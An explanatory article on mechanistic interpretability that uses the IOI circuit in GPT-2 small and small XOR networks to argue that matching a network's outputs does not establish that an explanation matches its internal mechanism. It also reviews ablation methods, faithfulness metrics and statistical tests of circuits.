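# Output matching and internal matching: when an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour by a different mechanism

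## Circuits, ablation and the task used as the running example

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. A circuit is a small part of the network that a researcher proposes as the cause of a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking that the outputs barely change. A circuit can pass this test and still be a wrong account of the network, because two systems can produce the same outputs by different steps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, construct an extreme case from two tiny networks whose outputs follow exactly the same law at the delay they studied. In one network the input reaches the output through all the other units, and in the other it travels along a single path.

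Much of the work on this problem in language models builds on a task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed a circuit for this task, and that circuit has been a standard test case since.

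### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back in. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it. The layers come in blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). If $e$ is the embedding, and $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP layer in block $i$, then after $L$ blocks the residual stream at a given position is

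$$r^{(L)} = e + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}\right)$$

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. A head moves information from one token position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can draw on; the better a key matches the query, the more attention that position gets. The head moves information in the form of a third vector, the value, which it computes at the attended position. MLP layers process each position separately, passing its vector through a layer of neurons and adding the result to the stream.

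After the last block, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability, but only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. For IOI, researchers therefore track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. At that value, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms).

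The logit difference usefully ignores components that raise the logits of both names equally, for instance because the sentence calls for a name. However, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that it can rise when an intervention lowers the logit of the wrong name without raising that of the right one.

Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can take one component's term and compute what it adds to the logit difference, which is the component's direct effect. The result is slightly approximate because the model rescales the whole vector just before the unembedding. For example, a head that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 has a direct effect of 1 in favour of "Mary". The head may also have an indirect effect if its output changes what later components compute.

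Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They run the model on an IOI prompt, replace one head's output with its output on a different prompt, hold all the other heads at their original outputs, and measure the change in the logit difference. The MLP layers still recompute, so the "direct" effect measured this way includes routes through MLP layers and is a little broader than the head's own term in the sum.

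### Testing a circuit by ablation

The computation from prompt to logits forms a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which one component's output enters another's input. A circuit is a subgraph, and the rest of the model is its complement. Researchers choose how fine-grained the nodes are. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions, and their circuit of 26 heads includes 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used single MLP neurons and found that on the order of a hundred of them could control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

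The usual test of a circuit goes like this:

1. Run the full model on a prompt and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same prompt, but overwrite the activation (the output value) of every component in the complement with a substitute that carries no information about this prompt.
3. Let the circuit's own components compute as usual from whatever now reaches them.
4. Read the output, and compare it with the first one over many prompts.

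Step 2 is ablation. The circuit always runs inside the full model, with substitute values coming in from all the components around it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed on the IOI circuit that the choice of substitute can change the score a good deal.

Four substitutes for a component's activation are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts, so it removes only what varies across those prompts. Resample ablation uses the component's activation on another prompt. Optimal ablation uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the full model's. In practice, researchers search for that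 constant by gradient descent.

Replacing a component's output deletes information about the prompt, but it may also insert false information, so that later components respond as if the prompt had been different. Li and Janson (2024) introduced optimal ablation, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, to measure the damage from deletion while including as little as possible of the damage from false information.

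For IOI, Wang and colleagues took averages over ABC prompts, which keep the sentence template but use three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In every ordinary IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over those prompts would have preserved the duplication, which the model needs to solve the task. The ABC average removes this information but keeps the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next.

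The result of the test is usually a single number, the faithfulness score. Let $m$ be the average of the task score, normally the logit difference, with $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit with its complement ablated, and $\varnothing$ for the model with every node ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. The circuit's score is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, so it recovers 80% of the logit difference that full ablation removed. The score can also exceed 1. A circuit with an average of 3.8 would score 1.1, which can happen when the researcher has left out components that push against the correct answer. Because the formula uses averages, a circuit that overshoots the full model on some prompts and falls short on others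 can still score near 1.

The main alternative to a task score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the circuit's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the full model's. It is zero only when the two agree exactly, and a deviation in either direction counts against the circuit. Its drawback, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also picks up a lot of variation unrelated to the behaviour in question.

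### Activation patching

Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher saves activations from a run on one prompt and inserts them into a run on another. The two prompts are normally a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in some chosen respect. An IOI prompt and its ABC counterpart are one such pair.

Noising means running the model on the clean prompt and inserting activations from the corrupted one. If the behaviour breaks, the patched components were necessary to maintain it. Denoising does the reverse, inserting clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt. If the behaviour returns, those activations were sufficient to restore it. The circuit test with resample ablation applies noising to every component outside the circuit at once, and the circuit passes if the behaviour survives.

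Noising and denoising can identify different components as important. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, denoising A or B restores the behaviour, and noising just one has no effect. Redundant heads fit the second case, so an experimenter who removes heads one at a time can easily miss them.

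Denoising can also leave the earlier steps of a computation unexamined. The clean activation of a late component carries the results of all the clean computation before it, so restoring that one activation can bring back the whole behaviour. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so if both call for a name, it will not find the components that make the model expect one.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

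Wang and colleagues generated their IOI prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. They labelled four token positions. IO is the indirect object ("Mary"), S1 and S2 are the first and second occurrence of the subject ("John"), and END is the last token of the prompt ("to"), where the model makes its prediction. GPT-2 small gives IO a higher logit than S on 99.3% of the prompts. The algorithm that they claim the model implements is short:

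1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Seven classes of attention head do this, and they are easiest to follow in order from the start of the network to its end. Duplicate token heads attend from S2 back to S1 and write a signal at S2 that this token has occurred before, and where. Previous token heads and induction heads provide the same signal by a second route. Previous token heads copy information about S1 onto the token after it ("went" in the example). Induction heads generally attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. At S2, they therefore attend to "went", and their output also indicates the position of S1.

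S-inhibition heads carry the signal to END. They attend to S2, and their output enters the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". Name mover heads raise the logit of whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Negative name mover heads attend in the same way but lower the name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little, but they take over the copying when the name mover heads are ablated.

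| Head class | Heads (layer.head, counted from 0) | Position where they act |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END |

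The evidence for these roles is uneven. It is good for the name movers. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The S-inhibition heads also passed a fairly demanding test. They carry two signals, one for which name occurs twice and one for where that name first appeared. Patching in their outputs from prompts where both signals pointed to the wrong name moved the average logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John". Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99 and reversing only the name signal gave 1.77, so the position signal matters more. But Wang and colleagues list several checks of the duplicate token and induction heads that they left out for lack of time.

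With its complement ablated, the circuit had an average logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues report this as 87% of the model's performance, a plain ratio without the subtraction of $m(\varnothing)$ that later work adds. They ablated only attention heads and left every MLP layer active. When they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% is therefore the performance of 26 heads together with all the MLP layers, whose role they left for later work. The circuit also failed the hardest version of the completeness test they proposed.

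Researchers in 2026 still test new methods on this circuit, although GPT-2 small is long obsolete as a language model. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, use it to ask whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A study by He and colleagues runs the task on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. Part of the circuit's appeal is that other researchers established the roles of its heads years ago. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) gives this as its reason for using the circuit as an outside check, after experiments on components that its authors had picked themselves. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies the task to three sizes of GPT-2 and to the newer LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

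## What it means to match outputs and to match internals

A faithfulness score compares outputs, not the steps that lead to them. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew this distinction about four decades ago by separating two grades of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input-output function. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the basic operations it uses. A machine that passes the Turing test has shown only weak equivalence with a human.

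Comparing neural networks requires more precise terms than these, because their outputs are real numbers that rarely match exactly, and two networks may match on some inputs or in some components but not in others.

### Three kinds of match

Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit, or any other system that someone proposes as an explanation of $M$. Every comparison between them is relative to a set of inputs $D$, a measure of distance $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The two have an output match if

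$$d\big(C(x),\, M(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

For IOI, $D$ might be all the prompts that the 15 templates can generate, and $d$ the gap between the two logit differences. The faithfulness score is a looser test, because it compares only averages over $D$.

To compare internals, a researcher also needs a correspondence, which pairs each component $k$ of $C$ with a component, or a group of components, of $M$. When $C$ is a circuit, the pairing is obvious: head 9.9 in the circuit goes with head 9.9 in the full model. When $C$ is an algorithm in words, such as "remove every name that occurs more than once", the researcher has to say which heads hold the repeated names. The researcher also has to supply a translation $t_k$ from the activations of those heads to values of the variable. Let $C_k(x)$ be the value of $k$ on input $x$, and $M_k(x)$ the activation of its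 partner in the full model. The two systems have an activation match if

$$d\big(C_k(x),\, t_k(M_k(x))\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every paired } k$$

For a circuit, $t_k$ simply leaves the activation as it is.

The third comparison needs a set of interventions $I$. Each intervention $i$ overwrites some components of $M$ with chosen values, and its counterpart $i^*$ overwrites the corresponding components of $C$ with the translated values. If $M_i(x)$ and $C_{i^*}(x)$ are the outputs that result, the two systems have an intervention match if

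$$d\big(C_{i^*}(x),\, M_i(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in D \text{ and every } i \in I$$

The interventions can be ablations or interchange interventions. An interchange intervention sets an internal value to what it would be on another input. "Internal match" is the general name for activation match and intervention match.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, worked out an exact version of this idea, with no tolerance. They start from a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$ (the network) and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ (the proposed algorithm). They sort the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group for everything the algorithm omits. A map turns the values of each group into a value of the matching high-level variable. Together these maps give a function $\tau$, which translates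 a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and a function $\omega$, which translates interventions. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. "Solve" stands for the values of all the variables once the model has run. A researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm, and both routes have to end in the same state. This is stricter than the definition of intervention match above, because it compares every variable of the algorithm and not only the output.

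### Two ways to compute XOR

The logical function XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is 1. Here are two systems that compute it:

- System 1 computes $p$ = $a$ OR $b$ and $q$ = $a$ AND $b$, then outputs $p$ AND NOT $q$.
- System 2 computes $r$ = $a$ AND NOT $b$ and $s$ = NOT $a$ AND $b$, then outputs $r$ OR $s$.

| Input ($a$, $b$) | System 1: $p$ | System 1: $q$ | System 1: output | System 2: $r$ | System 2: $s$ | System 2: output |
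|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs match on all four inputs, but the intermediate values differ on some inputs however they are paired. If $p$ is paired with $r$ and $q$ with $s$, both pairs disagree whenever $b$ is 1. If $p$ is paired with $s$ and $q$ with $r$, both pairs disagree whenever $a$ is 1.

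No translation can make the two systems' intermediates match, because neither system's intermediates determine the other's. Between (0, 1) and (1, 0), $p$ and $q$ keep their values while $r$ and $s$ change. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), $r$ and $s$ keep their values while $p$ and $q$ change.

The two systems also fail the intervention match when we force the first intermediate to 0 on the input (0, 1). In System 1, $p$ drops from 1 to 0, and the output becomes 0 AND NOT 0, which is 0. In System 2, $r$ was already 0, so the output stays 1.

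On inputs with $b$ = 0, the two systems agree on the output and on both intermediates. An intervention can still distinguish them. On (1, 0), forcing the second intermediate to 1 gives 1 AND NOT 1 = 0 in System 1 and 1 OR 1 = 1 in System 2. But $q$ and $s$ are always 0 when $b$ = 0, so an interchange intervention using only values from these inputs would not reveal the difference.

System 3 computes $p$ and $q$ exactly as System 1 does, but does not use them to produce its output, which it looks up in a table of the four possible inputs. It agrees with System 1 on the output, $p$ and $q$ for every input. Forcing $p$ to 0 on (0, 1) still leaves its output at 1. Philosophers have long used larger lookup tables in the same way. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) describes a machine that finds every conversational reply in a table, and so behaves outwardly like a thinking system but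 has none of its internal mechanisms.

### Which match implies which

These small systems settle most of the logical relations.

| Inference | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Output match to activation match | No | Systems 1 and 2 |
| Output match to intervention match | No | Systems 1 and 2 |
| Activation match to intervention match | No | Systems 1 and 3 |
| Activation match to output match | Only if the paired components include the output, or fix it in the same way in both systems | Two systems can share a hidden layer and use it differently |
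| Intervention match to output match | Only if $I$ includes the empty intervention, which changes nothing | Overwriting both $p$ and $q$ every time tests only the last step |
| Intervention match to activation match | Only if the researcher also compares intermediates, and $I$ includes the empty intervention | A component that the output ignores can take any value |

Constructive abstraction meets the conditions in the last two rows, so it implies both output match and activation match for the variables the algorithm includes.

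Logic gates are a convenient illustration, but one might suspect that trained networks have less freedom than this. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that a simple kind of network has a lot of it. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. The hidden layer is $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 h$. Take any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$, and the output does not change:

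$$W_2 Q^{-1} Q W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Every hidden vector, however, has changed from $h$ to $Qh$. A researcher who allows linear translations between the two hidden layers would still find that the activations match. But the input weights can also carry features of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them, and no linear translation can recover these features from a hidden layer that lacks them. To show how little the task constrains the hidden activations, Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden activations, plotted together, formed a picture of an elephant. They also reshaped the hidden activations of a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits into a picture of two elephants, without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set.

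However, Braun and colleagues proved that among their linear networks, those that best withstand random noise in the weights have hidden layers that are all alike up to rotation and reflection. If training favours such networks, shared internals may be common, but a researcher could not infer this from the outputs.

Matching the hidden layer does not guarantee matching outputs, because two networks with the same $W_1$ but different $W_2$ have the same hidden layer and can produce different outputs. If two systems share their output weights, an exact match in the last hidden layer carries over to the output, but a difference of $\varepsilon$ in that layer can grow to $\lVert W_2 \rVert\,\varepsilon$ in the output, where $\lVert W_2 \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $W_2$ can stretch a vector.

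*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives functional similarity from representational similarity. Its apparent conflict with Braun and colleagues comes from different definitions. It treats representational similarity as similarity on one very demanding task, reconstructing the whole input, and whatever preserves the input also preserves everything that follows from it. That guarantee concerns what someone could extract from a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues asked what the network's own output weights do with it.

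He and colleagues found a related case in which an experimenter can tell networks apart by intervening but not by recording. In one of their five-unit networks, two units are hidden from the experimenter. Recordings of the other three depend only on the product of the hidden units' reliabilities, no matter how long the recordings are. Networks with the same product but different individual reliabilities therefore look identical until the experimenter sets one hidden unit to a chosen value.

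### Why an output match cannot establish a mechanism

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a mechanism is a claim about intermediate causes, that is, about which quantities a system computes on the way and how each one affects the next.
2. Two systems with different intermediate causes can have the same input-output function.
3. Therefore, an output match alone cannot establish the claim.

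The XOR example proves premise 2, but the premise also holds for transformers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of them sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They generated 100 transformers from each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to tell whether one of these networks sorts or counts.

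The 600 transformers may make different mistakes, so an experimenter who ran enough tests might separate some of them by their outputs. But no test of outputs at the chosen delay can separate the two tiny networks that He and colleagues built. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

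The word "alone" in the conclusion is important. A circuit that fails to match the model's outputs is a doubtful explanation whatever its internals look like, so matching them is a real test. A circuit also consists of the model's own components with their own weights, which makes it a better candidate than an arbitrary system with the same outputs. But ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to those components, which may then behave differently than they do in the intact model.

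Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some distribution of data, to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer closely match the model's. Later in the paper they describe explanatory faithfulness as a match in causal structure at every stage, which is a stronger requirement than the activation match in their formal definition. System 3, as an explanation of System 1, would satisfy the definition because all its intermediate values are right, but its causal structure is wrong. Sun and Toneva warn of a similar problem when researchers start from an algorithm and look for components that line up with it. Finding such components is necessary, but the model may still be doing something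 else.

Oh and Jin (2026) make a parallel argument from the philosophy of science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They consider scientists who train a network to predict a natural phenomenon and then study the network to learn about the phenomenon. They imagine two networks that predict it perfectly on every input, only one of which has an internal structure that matches the phenomenon's. A scientist could have a perfectly accurate explanation of either network, but she could not tell from the explanation's accuracy or the network's reliability which of the two she has. If she assumes that her network's structure matches the phenomenon's and it does, she is right by luck.

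For circuits, the full model corresponds to the phenomenon and the circuit to the scientist's network. The analogy is imperfect because scientists often have limited access to the workings of a phenomenon, whereas interpretability researchers can record and overwrite any activation in the full model. Oh and Jin's argument therefore counts against output tests of circuits, but it does not show that experiments cannot test whether a circuit matches the model's mechanism.

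### Whether the difference matters

Some interpretability researchers hold a version of the view that if two mechanisms give the same outputs on every input that will ever matter, the difference between them may be of no practical interest. This came up in a dispute about cross-layer transcoders, which are trained stand-ins for a model's MLP layers. One side tied faithfulness to behaviour on new kinds of input, so that a wrong circuit is a problem only to the extent that it leads to wrong predictions there. The other side considered faithfulness a stronger claim. Two models might both multiply any numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would match on every new input, even though their circuits would differ.

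The multiplication example shows that matching outputs is different from matching internals, but it doesn't show why matching internals matters. If the purpose is prediction, matching outputs seems to be enough. Oh and Jin concede that, with scientific models, a scientist can be justified in trusting an accurate prediction without knowing how the network arrived at it.

Researchers can test only some of the inputs that matter. Oh and Jin discuss networks that another group trained to detect a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, partly by relying on the edges of the image and on the markers that show which side of the body is which. On images from new hospitals, they lost about half their performance. Knowing what the networks relied on would have given researchers a useful warning. Still, this case fits the behavioural view, because the networks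 failed in their outputs on new inputs, and their internals mattered only as evidence about those outputs.

Editing a model is harder to fit into the behavioural view. Suppose someone wants to stop a network from giving 1 on (1, 0) without affecting (0, 1). If the network is System 2, setting $r$ to 0 does that. If the network is System 1 but the editor mistakes it for System 2, the corresponding edit sets $p$ to 0, and the output becomes 0 on every input, even though both explanations predicted the unedited network perfectly. A defender of the behavioural view can fairly reply that the outputs of edited networks are behaviour too, but this amounts to asking for an intervention match.

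Much the same is true of diagnosis. Suppose a network is meant to compute XOR but outputs 1 on (1, 1), and is right on every other input. This happens in System 1 if $q$ is stuck at 0, and in System 2 if $r$ loses its "NOT $b$" and becomes $a$. Both faulty systems compute $a$ OR $b$, so their outputs match on every input, and the engineer has to look inside to find which part to repair.

| Purpose | Match it needs |
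|---|---|
| Predicting outputs on inputs like those already tested | Output match on those inputs |
| Predicting outputs on new kinds of input | Output match there; where nobody can test it in advance, an internal match is evidence for it |
| Editing the model | Intervention match for the planned edits, including on inputs outside the task |
| Diagnosing a failure | Activation match on the failing inputs, to find where the values go wrong, and intervention match, to confirm that this caused the failure |

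The right tolerance also depends on the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. Researchers also have to choose how to measure distance. A measure that weights every direction in an activation vector equally will count differences that have no effect on the output, and it may give little weight to a small difference that later layers amplify.

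## How far output tests can narrow the candidates

An output match always leaves more than one mechanism possible. The number depends on the network and on how strict the test is, and in a very small network a researcher can count the possible mechanisms.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then ran every possible subnetwork with all the other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning subnetworks that made no mistakes on the validation data.

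Méloux and colleagues next asked what the neurons in each perfect circuit might be computing. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 when both its inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If the researcher treats activations above 0.3 as 1, the neuron is an OR gate. If the cut-off is 0.7, it is an AND gate. Both interpretations are consistent with everything the neuron does, and each leads to different interpretations of the neurons in the next layer. The researchers found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

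They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation and would fit in a network of this depth. They tested two of them on the trained network, using interchange interventions to check whether groups of neurons responded as the algorithm's variables should. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to place them in the network. So even a test that goes beyond outputs did not show which algorithm was right for this network.

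Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or if they put the same algorithm in different neurons. A perfect circuit with one useless connection added also counts as another perfect circuit. The number of really different accounts of how the network computes XOR is therefore much smaller than 45,543, though it is more than one.

The totals grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the neurons per hidden layer from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are undercounts because they had to skip the denser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. But the totals fell when they trained a single network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates.

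Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model. The largest network that Méloux and colleagues examined classifies handwritten digits as zero or one, and they could search only its last few layers, which are three neurons wide. They found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers. Each can be joined to the unchanged earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

These results show that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and that making a network bigger does not by itself help. They give no estimate for GPT-2 small. A language model has to use its components for far more than a network that computes one logic gate does, and the fall in the totals with extra gates suggests that this leaves less room for alternative explanations. XOR also has only four inputs (plus some noise), whereas IOI has thousands of prompts, each of which could rule out a candidate.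 Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale has to show why.

Preferring the simplest candidate would not have narrowed the list to one in these experiments, and it is hard to see why one extra neuron should rule out a different explanation. The alternative is to use more demanding output tests.

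### From averages to single inputs

The faithfulness score is among the least demanding output tests, and even its value depends on how the researcher averages over prompts. Let $Q$ be the change in the full model's score between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, and $Q'$ the same change for the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish between averaging the ratio $Q'/Q$ over all prompts and dividing the sum of all the $Q'$ by the sum of all the $Q$.

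Averaging the ratios $Q'/Q$ across prompts can give a very different result from dividing the sum of $Q'$ by the sum of $Q$. Suppose that $Q$ is 4 and $Q'$ is 3.8 on one prompt, while $Q$ is 0.1 and $Q'$ is 0.5 on another. The ratios are 0.95 and 5, so their average is about 3, far from the value of 1 that equal quantities would give. The ratio of the sums is 4.3/4.1, or about 1.05, which suggests an excellent match. Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of the sums because it gives little weight to prompts on which the model hardly responds. But it also lets the shortfall on the first prompt offset the excess on the second. Averaging the absolute gaps, here 0.2 and 0.4, avoids both problems.

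Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement and, instead of averaging over prompts, measured how far $Q'/Q$ was from 1 on each one. On most prompts from one template the deviation was low, but on one prompt it was about 20. They had extracted a separate circuit for every prompt, so this deviation did not come from using a circuit built for the average prompt. The extreme deviations came mostly from prompts where $Q$ was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation is largely benign because most of it comes from dividing by a tiny number.

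Good agreement on a single prompt is no more informative than bad agreement. On the prompt just mentioned, a circuit with only 31 edges had a deviation of 0.267. When Wu and colleagues allowed the circuit more edges, the deviation rose to around 80 before falling again. The larger circuits contained more of the model, so they were presumably closer to it overall. Their explanation is that two functions can have the same value at one point and differ everywhere else, like two curves that cross once.

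There are 16 functions of two binary inputs, and eight of them agree with XOR on (0, 1), including the one that always outputs 1. Testing each further input halves the number of matching functions, so it takes all four inputs to single out XOR. For a task like IOI, there are so many possible prompts that a researcher can only test a sample.

Checking many prompts one at a time is much better than averaging over them, because an output match depends on the largest gap. Zhang and colleagues cite *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) for the finding that averages can miss substantial disagreements on individual inputs. One prompt with a large gap is enough to refute a claimed match, but failing to find one proves little if the search covered a small part of the possible prompts. The search should also measure the raw gap, because a ratio would steer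 it towards prompts where $Q$ is nearly zero.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Even with a sensible measure of the gap, it's not obvious how small a gap has to be before it counts as good. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tried to answer this with statistical tests. Three of their tests compare a circuit with an ideal:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each have the higher task score on about half the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
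- Independence: after a researcher ablates the circuit, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing a useless edge would. To find out what a useless edge does, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers that other researchers had compiled from hand-written programs, so the true circuits were known. These two passed all three tests. The IOI circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three. For IOI, the team could remove about 20% of the edges with little effect.

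Failing the equivalence test does not necessarily mean that a circuit matches the model poorly. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 above the model's would fail because it would have the higher score every time, while a circuit that was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest would pass. Failing the independence test is more informative because it means that the rest of the model still carries information about the task. A pass on either test is weaker evidence than a failure, because it only means that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often the tests would miss one.

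Two further tests compare a circuit with random circuits instead of an ideal, and the IOI circuit did well on both. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, and ablating it did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size.

However, a random circuit with 90% of the model's edges is a weaker baseline than its size suggests, because its outputs get worse if the task depends on any of the missing 10%. Outperforming it shows that the IOI circuit contains edges the task needs, but a subnetwork that produced the correct name by a different mechanism from the model's would also outperform it.

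When Shi and colleagues ablated the IOI circuit by replacing its activations with those from a corrupted prompt, performance fell more than when they replaced the activations of the entire model. They concluded that the damage from ablating a circuit is not enough to judge whether the circuit is correct.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives another reason to think that random circuits are a weak baseline. Li and Subramani extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP layers for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five language models. For most of the tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition. They then compared each task's own circuit with the circuits of the other five tasks. On average, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points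 more with one extraction method, and by 5.4 points more with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which the model seems to need for almost any task.

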